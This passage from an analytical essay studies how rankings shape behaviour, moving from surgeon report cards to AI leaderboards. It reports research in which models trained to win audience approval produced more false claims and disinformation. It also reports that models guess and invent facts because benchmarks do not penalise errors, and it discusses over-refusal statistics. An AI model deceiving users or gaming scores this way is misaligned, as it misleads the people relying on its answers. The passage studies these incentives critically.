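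This is consistent with Mount Sinai's point that most surgeons are statistically indistinguishable. Chance can easily reverse the order of two surgeons with similar rates, but much of the luck cancels out in a group's average.

Yet patients did not move towards the better performers. Jha and Epstein found no link between a hospital's or surgeon's results and later changes in market share. After the results were published, however, 20% of surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped performing bypass surgery in New York, compared with 5% of the rest.

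A bad rating may not have caused all of these departures. The median age of the surgeons who left was 61, so some would have retired anyway, and 10 of the 18 who answered the researchers' questions said the report card had not influenced them. Of the 25 surgeons the researchers traced, nine had retired, seven had taken jobs without patients, and nine were still doing bypass operations outside New York. The last group's departure may have improved New York's average without benefiting their new patients.

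The surgeons who leave can also include good ones who had bad luck. Epstein warned in the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings* (2006) that labelling the wrong doctors as poor performers would be "extraordinarily disruptive". In California, according to HealthLeaders, four of 12 surgeons with a high-mortality label stopped performing the operation, but the drop in these surgeons' caseloads did not account for the state's steep fall in deaths. Most of that fall must have come from other causes, such as better care or different patients.

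Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2004), in *Quality report cards, selection of cardiac surgeons, and racial disparities*, found that publishing surgeons' death rates affected patients' choices. They examined which surgeons 13,078 elderly New Yorkers had in 1991 and 1992, around the first release of the rates in December 1991. Patients and their doctors could already guess at a surgeon's quality from clues such as experience and hospital, so the researchers split each surgeon's death rate into a part that these clues predicted and a remainder that only the report card revealed.

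Before publication, the remainder made no significant difference to which surgeon a patient had. Afterwards, each extra percentage point of it lowered the odds that a patient had that surgeon by about 6%. The surgeon's experience also mattered less after publication, as one would expect if people had found a better guide to quality.

The two findings can be reconciled because an effect of 6% is small. A surgeon with 100 patients a year and a death rate one percentage point higher than expected would treat about six fewer, a smaller change than might occur by chance. Mukamel and colleagues could detect such a shift because they modelled individual choices and allowed for distance and for each referring doctor's usual hospital. Jha and Epstein looked at market shares, where the shift would be much harder to see.

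They also studied a much longer period, from 1989 to 2002. People learned something new from the first report, but they had no reason to switch surgeons when a later report put the same ones near the top.

Publication may also have changed which patients got the best surgeons without changing market shares. Mukamel and colleagues found that afterward, patients from areas with little education became more likely to have surgeons whose visible characteristics predicted a high death rate. They suggest that better-informed patients had filled the better surgeons' schedules.

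Bad ratings may matter more than good ones. McLean notes in *The Impact of Provider-specific Report Cards on Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Volume* that hospitals lose operations after a bad report but rarely gain market share after a good one. Cutler and colleagues similarly found that hospitals lost about a tenth of the average volume after the state named them for high mortality. Only a few hospitals received that label, so their losses could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of all hospitals. Patients probably responded a little, mostly to new information and to bad news.

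### Why surgeons improved if few patients left

Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, tried to separate surgeons' fear of losing patients from their other reasons to improve. He compared bypass operations in Pennsylvania in 1994–95 with those from 2000 onwards, after the state released a widely available report card in 1998.

Kolstad's method relies on the fact that, before report cards, surgeons knew how many of their patients died but not how many an average surgeon would have lost with the same patients. Suppose a surgeon's raw death rate is 3% and the report card gives an adjusted rate of 4%. The surgeon learns that the patients were easier than average, so the results are worse than they seemed. Kolstad used the gap between the two rates to measure how much each surgeon learned from the report card. The gap had almost no relationship with later changes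 in a surgeon's number of patients, so improvements that followed this new information were probably not a response to demand.

Kolstad describes a New York hospital that improved its care after such news. It already collected detailed data and reviewed its cases, but the state's report showed that its patients were less severely ill than staff had thought, so a death rate that had seemed acceptable was in fact poor. The hospital investigated, changed its practices and lowered its adjusted death rate.

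To estimate the effect of demand, Kolstad modelled how patients chose among surgeons in their region, taking account of distance and past results. He then calculated how many patients each surgeon would gain or lose because of publication. Surgeons who stood to lose patients would lose an average of 1.3 per quarter, out of about 30 operations. Finally, he predicted how far death rates would have fallen with each motive alone:

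| Motives in the model | Predicted fall in the adjusted death rate |
|---|---|
| Neither (no report card) | 0.07 percentage points |
| Patient demand only | 0.19 points |
| News about performance only | 0.52 points |
| Both | 0.64 points |

The actual fall was 0.72 points, from an average of 3.42% in 1994–95. The model predicts a fall of 0.07 points without a report card. Beyond that, demand contributed 0.12 points and news about performance contributed 0.45, nearly four times as much. Kolstad analysed only surgeons who were operating both before and after publication, so departures can't explain the result.

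He calls the larger effect "intrinsic", but the word covers every motive other than money. A surgeon may want to do good work, rank above colleagues or avoid embarrassment in front of them, and the data don't distinguish between these motives. They can fairly be called professional pride if the term includes vanity and shame.

The exact ratio is uncertain. Surgeons who have had bad luck tend to improve the next time without doing anything differently, and Kolstad's results depend heavily on how he allows for this. Surgeons with the worst news improved by about 2.5 points more than those with no news before the adjustment for starting death rate, and by about 0.6 points more after it.

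Changes in recording could also account for part of the effect. Kolstad checked whether surgeons had improved their rates by choosing healthier patients and found that, if anything, surgeons who had received more news went on to treat patients with more recorded risk factors. He reasonably takes this as evidence against selection. But if a surgeon reacted to a bad rating by recording illnesses more thoroughly, his patients would also show more risk factors, and his adjusted rate would fall.

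Kolstad's "before" period also already included some of the influence he wanted to measure. Pennsylvania had issued report cards since 1992, and although Kolstad says the early ones did not circulate widely, most surgeons who answered Schneider and Epstein's 1995 survey had already become more cautious. His main conclusion is still plausible, because other researchers also found that few patients changed surgeons.

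Kolstad suggests that if surgeons respond mainly to learning how they compare with their peers, public release matters less and more detailed clinical reports might work better. England's ambulance services are a partial counterexample, because they had the eight-minute target for years but many came close to meeting it only when it affected their published rating and their managers' jobs.

Surgeons in Pennsylvania and managers in England both changed what they did for reasons that had little to do with customers, so a ranking can influence the people it ranks even when customers ignore it. The same may be true of AI developers. Their engineers may want to beat a rival laboratory, and their executives may dread a headline about falling behind. There is no good evidence that a high place on Arena brings in customers, but that is a weak reason to think developers don't compete for one.

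## Why scoring one quality can weaken another

The English eye department that delayed follow-up appointments had a limited number of appointments, and only those for new patients counted towards its target. An AI developer faces a similar choice if work that raises a model's rank competes with work that makes the model safe. Economists have a simple way to calculate when rewarding one kind of work will reduce the other.

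### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it "for control purposes". His subject was monetary policy, but people now apply the idea, known as Goodhart's law, to almost any target. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

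Neither version covers how much damage to expect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a score as true quality plus an error and examines what happens when someone picks only the highest scores. A buyer who takes the top model out of hundreds probably gets a good one, but also one whose error raised its score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, so that very large ones are extremely rare, a higher score is still a sign of higher quality, but a weaker one as scores rise. If very large errors are fairly common, the top scores may come mostly from errors, and a model with an even higher score can be worse.

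They call the law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it does harm. Under the strong law, even a good measure is risky. By their rough estimate, a score that correlates at 0.9 with true quality is safe only for picking out the top half of candidates.

It is unclear which case fits AI leaderboards. Longer answers can probably raise a model's score only so far, which would make the harmful case less likely. A model that could persuade voters of anything would be closer to the harmful case.

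### A developer with two kinds of work

Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure, but it doesn't predict what people under pressure will neglect. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a theory of what they neglect. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover.

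In a small version of their model, an AI developer chooses how much effort to put into what the leaderboard ranks (q) and how much to put into safety (s). It tries to make this sum as large as possible:

Rq + bs − ½(q² + s² + 2kqs)

R is the reward for rank. The weight b stands for every other reason to work on safety, such as legal liability, customers who want a careful product, and conscience. The part after the minus sign is the burden of effort. Because of the squares, each further unit of effort adds more burden than the last. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how far the two efforts compete. If k is positive, effort on one makes effort on the other more burdensome.

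The developer keeps adding effort of each kind until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

R = q + ks

b = s + kq

Solving these two equations for s gives:

s = (b − kR) / (1 − k²)

Take b = 1 and k = 0.5. If R is 1, the developer puts 0.67 units of effort into safety and 0.67 into ranking. If R rises to 1.5, effort on ranking doubles to 1.33. Each further unit of safety work is now harder, but its benefit is still 1, so the developer cuts safety to 0.33. At R = 2 it stops working on safety, even though b hasn't changed and it cares about safety as much as it did at the start.

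The result is different for other values of k:

| Safety effort when b = 1 | k = 0.5 | k = 0 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| R = 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.33 |

If k is zero, the reward for rank has no effect on safety. If k is negative, work on either quality makes the other easier to improve, so a bigger reward for rank leads to more safety. This could happen if, for example, a developer trained its model to understand requests better, which would help it both answer harmless requests and recognise dangerous ones.

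The dispute over rankings is therefore largely about k and b. Someone who expects leaderboards to make AI less safe assumes that k is positive and that b is too small to make up for it. If k is 0.5, b would have to grow by half as much as R does to keep safety constant.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that it can be best not to reward the measured work at all. They used this to explain why contracts for home renovation seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. The homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would lead the builder to put less effort into both. A fixed fee works because most people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

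But nobody can put AI developers on a fixed fee. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, point out that the designer of a leaderboard cannot control the attention and reputation that come with a high rank, and can change only how the leaderboard scores models.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend assigning easily measured work and hard-to-measure work to different people. An AI company can have a separate safety team, but that team changes the same model as the other teams, so the separation helps less than it would in a factory.

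*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to AI benchmarks. It calculates how much each test question should count, based on the question's value to society, how easily developers can improve on it, and how noisy the results are. It measures value by what workers want from AI and leaves out harm to safety, so it doesn't estimate k.

### Whether safety and popularity compete

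The clearest evidence for a positive k is an experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that would win over an audience of 20 characters played by another AI model. They then checked the texts for problems such as false product claims, disinformation and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

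These problems became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stick to the truth. One model's rate of false product claims rose from 0.9% to as much as 1.4%, and its rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. In the tenth comparison, disinformation in the other model's posts fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%. Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

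El and Zou trained the models only to please, with no reward for honesty. Their experiment shows that honesty tends to suffer when a developer makes no effort to protect it, but not how much a developer would give up by protecting it.

Other researchers have made models more helpful without making them less safe. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tried to stop models from refusing harmless questions like "Where can I shoot a good photo?" They split each refusal in the training data into a stock apology and an explanation. Training on the explanations alone reduced these refusals and kept safety at a comparable level.

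*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a similar success. OpenAI trained models to help as much as they safely could, whereas older training taught models either to comply or to refuse. Human reviewers found the new models substantially more useful, and the models' safety scores also improved, especially for the most severe cases. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the reviewers came from outside the company and applied their own values.

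So k depends partly on the training method, and developers can lower it. But one such success does not prove that k is zero. Once a developer adopts the better method, a further push for votes may compete with safety again.

Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examined 21 models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. This result could hide a trade-off that each developer faces, because a skilled developer can do well on both measures and a careless one badly on both. Experiments that change the training of a single model avoid this problem.

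### How strong the other pressures are

The reward for ranking higher probably grows as models become more alike. Ten extra points of Arena score add 1.4 percentage points to a model's expected win rate against an equal rival, but only 0.5 against a rival 400 points away. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that the gap between the first and tenth models on Arena shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026.

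Raman and colleagues also found that developers improved most in the categories where they were behind. For every 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, such as mathematics or creative writing, its next model gained about 4.8 points more. This could happen because developers directed their effort by the rankings or because weak areas are simply easier to improve, and the researchers do not claim that the rankings caused it. None of the eight categories they studied was about safety.

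Their data on customers are also hard to interpret. On OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, those within 150 points of Arena's leader accounted for 70% of the text processed. Customers may have chosen these models for their rank or for their quality. The 150-point range is also very wide, since in November the tenth-place model was only 26 points behind the leader. The 70% figure suggests that developers need to be reasonably near the top, but not that they gain much by moving from fifth place to first.

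If the reward comes from rank itself, R is not the constant reward per unit of effort that the formula assumes. A small improvement can greatly benefit a developer just behind a rival, but it gains nothing for one far behind. Chen and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, there is generally no stable outcome in which every developer is content with its level of effort.

Safety work that competes with the effort to rank higher would be most at risk when two developers are nearly tied. The one behind makes a small push and overtakes, the other responds, and this continues until a further push would take more effort than first place is worth. One of them then gives up, the other can relax, and the contest starts again.

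El and Zou argue that b is low. The public usually suffers the harm from deception and disinformation, and companies may have to answer for it only if a court finds them liable. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because business customers have their own reasons to avoid a model that deletes files or invents facts. But a business that wants a reliable assistant has less reason to care whether the same model helps a stranger make a weapon, so b is probably higher for harms to paying customers than for harms to everyone else.

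It may also rise with R, because a developer at the top of the rankings has more users, gets more attention from journalists and regulators, and has more to lose from a scandal.

### How far the surgical evidence carries over

Refusing patients helps a surgeon's score, but refusing requests probably hurts a model's score on Arena, so the evidence from New York can't show that rankings make AI models more permissive. It does support the more general idea that people under pressure from a score may neglect what the score leaves out. The report cards left out patients who never had surgery, and Arena's votes leave out people outside the conversation.

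A different AI ranking could recreate the surgeons' incentive. Suppose a leaderboard ranked models higher the more often they refused, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. One model in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Another, Qwen-2.5-7B, refused 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones. If every answer was either a refusal or compliance, Airavata refused about 65% of all requests and Qwen about 50%. Airavata would rank higher despite doing worse on both kinds of request, and its developer could raise its score further by making it refuse more harmless ones.

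Developers also have less control over which prompts their models get than surgeons have over which patients they treat. Users write the prompts on Arena, so a developer can't improve its model's score by avoiding hard questions.

Over-refusal and dangerous answers also harm different people. A heart patient who is turned away suffers the harm directly and would object if asked. Someone who gets instructions for a weapon from an AI model is satisfied, and the potential victims have no vote. Voting should therefore discourage over-refusal fairly well, since it annoys the voter, but do a poor job of discouraging answers that endanger others. It also works badly when an answer harms voters without their noticing, as with flattering medical advice.

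When one surgeon refuses a patient, another may accept, which helps the patient. With AI, having alternatives makes safety harder to maintain. If nine models refuse to help with a weapon and a tenth agrees, the user still gets the help. A few developers who give in to the pressure to rank higher could therefore cause much of the harm, even if most resist it.

The decisions also differ in scale. Surgeons decide about one patient at a time, and even a surgeon who worries about report card figures may still agree to operate when faced with a frightened person. When a developer adjusts how readily its model refuses requests, it changes millions of conversations at once, without seeing any of the people affected. The developer's change is easier to detect, though, because researchers can send the same thousand prompts to the old and new versions of the model. Researchers studying surgeons have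 to compare different patients before and after a report card.

Finally, Singh and colleagues found that Arena had let a small group of companies practise by testing many versions of a model in private and releasing only the best. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (one standard deviation). On average, the highest-scoring version will score about 15 points too high, which is more than half the gap between first and tenth place in November.

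More votes would gradually remove that luck. But if the versions also differ in how readily they refuse, and voters dislike refusals, the winner will tend to be one of the more permissive versions, and it would still be more permissive after release. The company could end up with a less safe model without anyone having decided to make one. Surgeons can't select their results this way, because they can't repeat a year of operations and publish only the best one.

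### What the evidence on AI should show

If the multitask model describes AI developers correctly, and if k is positive, several things should be true:

- Models should lose votes when they refuse, including when the refusal is right. Otherwise, votes give developers no reason to weaken refusals.
- Developers should improve what voters notice at once, such as tone and layout, more than what voters rarely see, such as whether a model admits that it doesn't know.
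- A version that a developer makes only for a leaderboard should be less cautious than the version it sells, because liability and customers' complaints matter mainly for the product.
- Adding safety to a score should lead developers to work on it, and they should work on exactly what the score counts. If it counts only refusals of harmful requests, over-refusal should rise.

If models rose in the rankings while still refusing dangerous requests as reliably as before, that would count against the theory as an explanation of weaker safety. Either k would have to be close to zero or negative, or b would have to be growing fast enough to compensate.

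A fall in refusals would not be enough to confirm that developers are trading safety for rank, because customers also complain about refusals, and developers might respond to those complaints even without a leaderboard. Changes in the scoring rules are a better test. For example, when Arena began to correct for length and formatting, customers' tastes presumably stayed the same, but long answers with many headings no longer earned as many points. If developers had been training models to write such answers to raise their rank, their next models should have written fewer of them.

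## What a model loses in a ranking when it declines to answer

On Arena, a model that refuses a prompt rarely beats one that answers, so the votes can push developers towards more permissive models. Refusals affect a model's overall rank much less than individual votes, because most prompts give a model no reason to refuse. Tests with fixed questions can penalise a different kind of caution, when a model responds "I don't know" instead of making a guess that might be right.

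### How Arena's voters treat refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, examined nearly 50,000 Arena battles, each with one prompt and two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, a program that labelled the rest. The classifier separated ethical refusals, which object to the request itself ("I can't help with forging a letter"), from technical refusals, which cite a lack of ability or information ("I can't see live share prices"). Answers that attempted the task but included a disclaimer went into a separate group.

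| Type of answer | Battles won | Battles won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Normal answers won only 36% of the time because many battles ended without a winner. Refusals did slightly better overall than against normal answers, presumably because the other model sometimes refused too.

Ethical refusals did worse with voters than technical ones. Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit as a fact about the software but feel judged by an ethical refusal. The opposite result was also plausible, because voters could have taken ethical refusals as a sign of responsibility and technical ones as a sign of incompetence.

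Voters were more forgiving when the prompt was highly sensitive, for example when it concerned something illegal. They also preferred longer refusals that addressed the subject of the request to short stock apologies. Voters therefore distinguish to some extent between justified and unjustified refusals, but a justified refusal still loses votes. Pasch measured sensitivity with OpenAI's automatic moderation tool, which rates how sensitive a prompt looks, not whether an answer would help anyone do harm. The tool may rate a request for a murder scene in a novel as more sensitive than a polite question about growing a pathogen.

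### What refusals cost in points

Suppose a model wins half its battles when it answers but only 10% when it refuses, and it refuses 3% of prompts. Its overall win rate is:

0.97 × 50% + 0.03 × 10% = 48.8%

Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives the change in its Arena score:

400 × log₁₀(0.488 / 0.512) = −8.3

The refusals cost the model about 8 points. The 10% is close to Pasch's figure for ethical refusals, although Pasch counted ties and this calculation leaves them out. The loss grows almost in proportion to the share of prompts that the model refuses:

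| Prompts refused | Win rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 49.97% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 49.6% | 2.8 |
| 3% | 48.8% | 8.3 |
| 10% | 46.0% | 27.9 |

Eight points can move a model several places near the top of the ranking. In the first week of September, 15 points separated first place from tenth, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2026), in *AI大模型周榜*. By the last week of November, IT之家 reported, the gap had widened to 26 points, but 8 more points would still have lifted the tenth-place model to fifth. The margins of error in the top ten ranged from 3 to 10 points, so a gain of this size could be hard to detect in a new model's early results, though it would show once enough people had voted.

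The 3% is invented, and the true share may be much lower for current models. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) put 17 prompts about each of 400 books, half of them restricted titles, to six fairly recent models. The models refused 30 of 40,800 requests, or 0.07%, a rate that would lower a model's score by only a fifth of a point. Questions about books are mild, though, and some of Arena's users deliberately test what a model will refuse.

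Arena scores are also relative. If every leading model refused the same 3% of prompts, none would lose points to the others. A model loses points only for refusals its rivals don't share, so the pressure on a cautious developer grows as other developers become more permissive.

Suppose that 2.5 of the 3 percentage points are over-refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests, and the remaining 0.5 are refusals of dangerous ones. Answering the harmless requests would regain about 7 points. Answering the dangerous ones would add only 1.4 more, or less if voters are more forgiving of those refusals. A developer could therefore regain most of the lost points without making its model more dangerous, provided it can train the model to tell the two kinds of request apart.

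The last 1.4 points would still tempt developers in a close race. In late November the models ranked sixth to tenth were within 3 points of one another, and 1.4 more points would have lifted the tenth to eighth. Arena could remove the temptation by correcting for refusal as a feature of style, as it does for length, but it would then also stop penalising over-refusal.

### Whether the refusal itself puts users off

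People who send risky prompts may differ from other users, so simply comparing refused and answered prompts could confuse that difference with an effect of refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, addressed this problem by using the randomness of chatbots. A model picks its words partly by chance, so it may refuse a request in one conversation and grant it in another. In one example from the data, the model Vicuna-13b received an identical request for a violent gangster's speech in two conversations. The user left after it refused in one and carried on after it complied in the other.

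Few pairs match that well, so Kireyev also adjusted statistically for each prompt's content and its risk rating from a moderation tool. Kireyev measured whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply. The conversations came from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the site that ran Arena in its early days, but Kireyev used ordinary chats with a single model, not battles.

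The data allowed 13 precise estimates. In seven, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it shrank to 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points among WildChat's general users but only 2.9 in a sample chosen for its risky prompts, so the effect depends on who is asking as well as on the model.

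Kireyev's adjustments made a large difference for some models. When the older model Koala-13b refused users, they were 21 points less likely to continue than its other users. After Kireyev accounted for the prompts, the gap fell to 3 points, which could be due to chance. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies.

This problem is less serious for Pasch's comparison, because both models in a battle answer the same prompt from the same user. A user's tendency to leave early can't make one answer beat the other. A model that refuses a lot may also be worse at everything else, but that can hardly explain a 4% win rate against normal answers. Even the small Granite 4.1 8B should beat Arena's leader about 22% of the time, excluding ties.

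Continuing a conversation is also an imperfect sign of satisfaction. Refusals seemed to make users more likely to continue in only one estimate, an uncertain one for GPT-3.5, and 41% of the follow-up messages there were empty. An empty message made the model try again, and it often then produced what it had refused. Among the messages with text, 78% repeated or escalated the original request. These users were still trying to get what the model had refused, and on Arena they might well have voted for the other model. The six unclear results are therefore weak evidence that refusals don't lose votes.

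None of the models in Kireyev's study is among Arena's current leaders. The study also couldn't measure the effect for Llama-2-13b-chat, the most restrictive model in the data. That model refused 68% of risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that there were too few similar prompts it had answered to compare them with. Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products because enthusiasts and testers were overrepresented among the users. Arena's voters are probably similar, so the warning matters less for a ranking.

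Refusals could also change what people ask. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses Arena's votes to model which answer users prefer and whether they make risky requests at all. If people who expect a refusal stop asking, the votes will contain fewer refusals and understate how much users dislike them.

### Partial answers

A model can also decline part of a request. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate responses to requests, such as one for classic jokes. They assigned each participant a motive for each request. For the jokes, the participant might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone looking for jokes to turn into insults. Each response was a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of something related, a partial answer too general to act on, or a full answer.

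Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. Partial answers came next and, compared with full answers, lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the model again by less than half as much as flat refusals did. If partial answers also halved the loss of votes, the model in the earlier example would win 30% of the battles in which it held something back, and its loss would fall from 8 points to about 4.

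The experiment is a reason not to treat votes as moral judgements. Participants' ratings depended much less on the assigned motive than on whether the response matched what they expected. What they considered ethically appropriate also depended on how the model had responded, even after the researchers accounted for the motive.

One result seems to conflict with Pasch's. Participants with malicious motives reacted more negatively to correct refusals than participants with innocent motives did to mistaken ones, whereas Arena's voters were more lenient toward refusals of sensitive prompts. The requests in the experiment looked harmless and only the motive made them suspect, so even a correct refusal would have seemed unreasonable. The participants were also playing a role, and the researchers couldn't check how well they kept to it.

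Developers seem to have made little use of partial answers at the time. Zheng and colleagues found that nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave them less often than other kinds of refusal. They also tested six reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and so shape the responses it learns to give. The reward models often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal, and several scored flat refusals highest when the user's motive was malicious. OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages responses closer to those the participants liked.

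The partial answers that the researchers tested were not fully honest, because they were deliberately vague and did not mention that they left anything out. Someone with an innocent reason for asking might believe that the vague answer was all there was to know. A model could avoid this by saying that it is leaving out some details, although the ratings of refusals suggest that voters might like such an answer less.

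### When a model doesn't know

A model may also decline because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how people react to this in an experiment with 599 Americans. Each participant saw 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, some with a true answer and some with an invented one. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the questions had a statement that the system was unable to answer. The researchers call these responses refusals, but they are abstentions, because the questions were harmless and the stated reasons were missing or conflicting information.

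Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They rated true answers highest, invented answers second, and abstentions lowest. On average, true answers scored only about 0.75 points above invented ones, while answers overall, true or invented, scored about 1.9 points above abstentions.

Participants rated the invented answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones, but still found them more satisfying than no answer. A voter on Arena with the same tastes would choose a doubtful answer over an honest "I don't know". This is consistent with Pasch's finding that technical refusals, which include answers that cite a lack of information, won only 13% of battles against normal answers.

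Explaining an abstention seems to help less when abstentions are more frequent. In the groups that saw two abstentions, adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, which is still a poor rating. In the groups that saw four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance.

At the end, participants also rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. These ratings did not differ significantly whether the system had abstained four times or not at all. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty gave higher ratings to the system that always answered. So people can dislike an abstention without thinking less of the product. A battle on Arena usually covers a single exchange, so voters see no later answers that could make up for an abstention. Their votes may therefore exaggerate how much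 abstaining would hurt a developer in actual use.

The experiment also leaves out what happens after someone relies on a false answer. Participants had nothing at stake, and a person who had lost money on invented tax advice would presumably have preferred that the system abstain. Abstaining also didn't make participants trust the system more, since they didn't consider its other answers more accurate than those of a system that never abstained.

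### Why guessing pays on a test

Voters may notice a false answer and vote against it, but many tests with fixed questions don't penalize errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the vast majority of evaluations mark answers simply as right or wrong, so an abstention scores no better than an error.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models invent facts partly because tests score declining to answer the same as a wrong answer. They compare a model to a student in an exam. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and a blank earn nothing, the student should answer every question, because even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average. A developer that trains a model to do well on such tests will get one that guesses.

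The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. The researchers propose choosing a confidence level t, above which a model should answer, and setting the penalty for an error at t/(1−t). If the model's chance of being right is p, an answer is then worth on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. Suppose t is 0.75, which makes the penalty for a wrong answer 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, the answer is worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain.

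The rule also rewards a model for judging its own reliability accurately. A model that is 90% sure of its answers but right only half the time will keep answering and lose an average of one point per question. Kalai and colleagues want each test to state the confidence level in its instructions, so that a model doesn't have to guess how heavily errors are penalized and can answer more cautiously when they would do more harm.

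The penalty can reverse a ranking. Take two models that each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 of them right:

| Penalty for an error | Model that guesses | Model that abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 60 |
| 1 | 28 | 60 |
| 3 | −44 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests won't solve the problem while the tests that dominate leaderboards still reward guessing. They want to change how existing tests are scored instead. Suppose a leaderboard averages ten tests like the one above, and only one of them subtracts a point for each error. The guessing model scores 64 on nine tests and 28 on the tenth, for an average of 60.4. The abstaining model averages 60, so it still ranks lower.

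Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that an attempt that might fail can still be useful in programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. An invented legal precedent is harder to check, and the user may have no reason to suspect it.

### Rankings that subtract points for errors

Artificial Analysis built a test on this principle in late 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. This is the rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues with the confidence threshold t set at 0.5, so answering raises a model's expected score when it is more likely to be right than wrong. At launch, all but three of the tested models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

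Penalizing errors sometimes changes the order at the top. In a September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, with 67%, but GPT-6 Astra led the net score (right minus wrong) by 44 to 43. Astra was not among the top three for right answers, so it must have got at most 65% right and at most about 21% wrong, compared with about 24% wrong for Fable.

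In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in both accuracy, at 79%, and net score, at 67.

The size of the penalty matters as much as its existence. Claude 4.1 Opus led the original test until Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November 2025. Of the questions that Gemini didn't get right, it had answered 88% wrongly instead of abstaining, as the news site The Decoder reported. It still won because it knew more. The next table works out the scores for both pairs of models, using Gemini's 56% of right answers from a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard:

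| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | −58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 39% | 17 | −60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 43 | −5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | at most 65% | at most 21% | 44 | at least 2 |

With a penalty of 3, the two older models would be about level, and Astra's lead over Fable would grow from 1 point to at least 7. These results are recalculated from rounded figures, and the models might have abstained more often if the test instructions had stated a higher penalty. The right penalty depends on the purpose. A penalty of 1 may suit a pub quiz, but someone checking whether two medicines are safe together would want a much higher one.

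Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't right. It is a poor basis for a ranking because a model can get 0% by declining every question. In September, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

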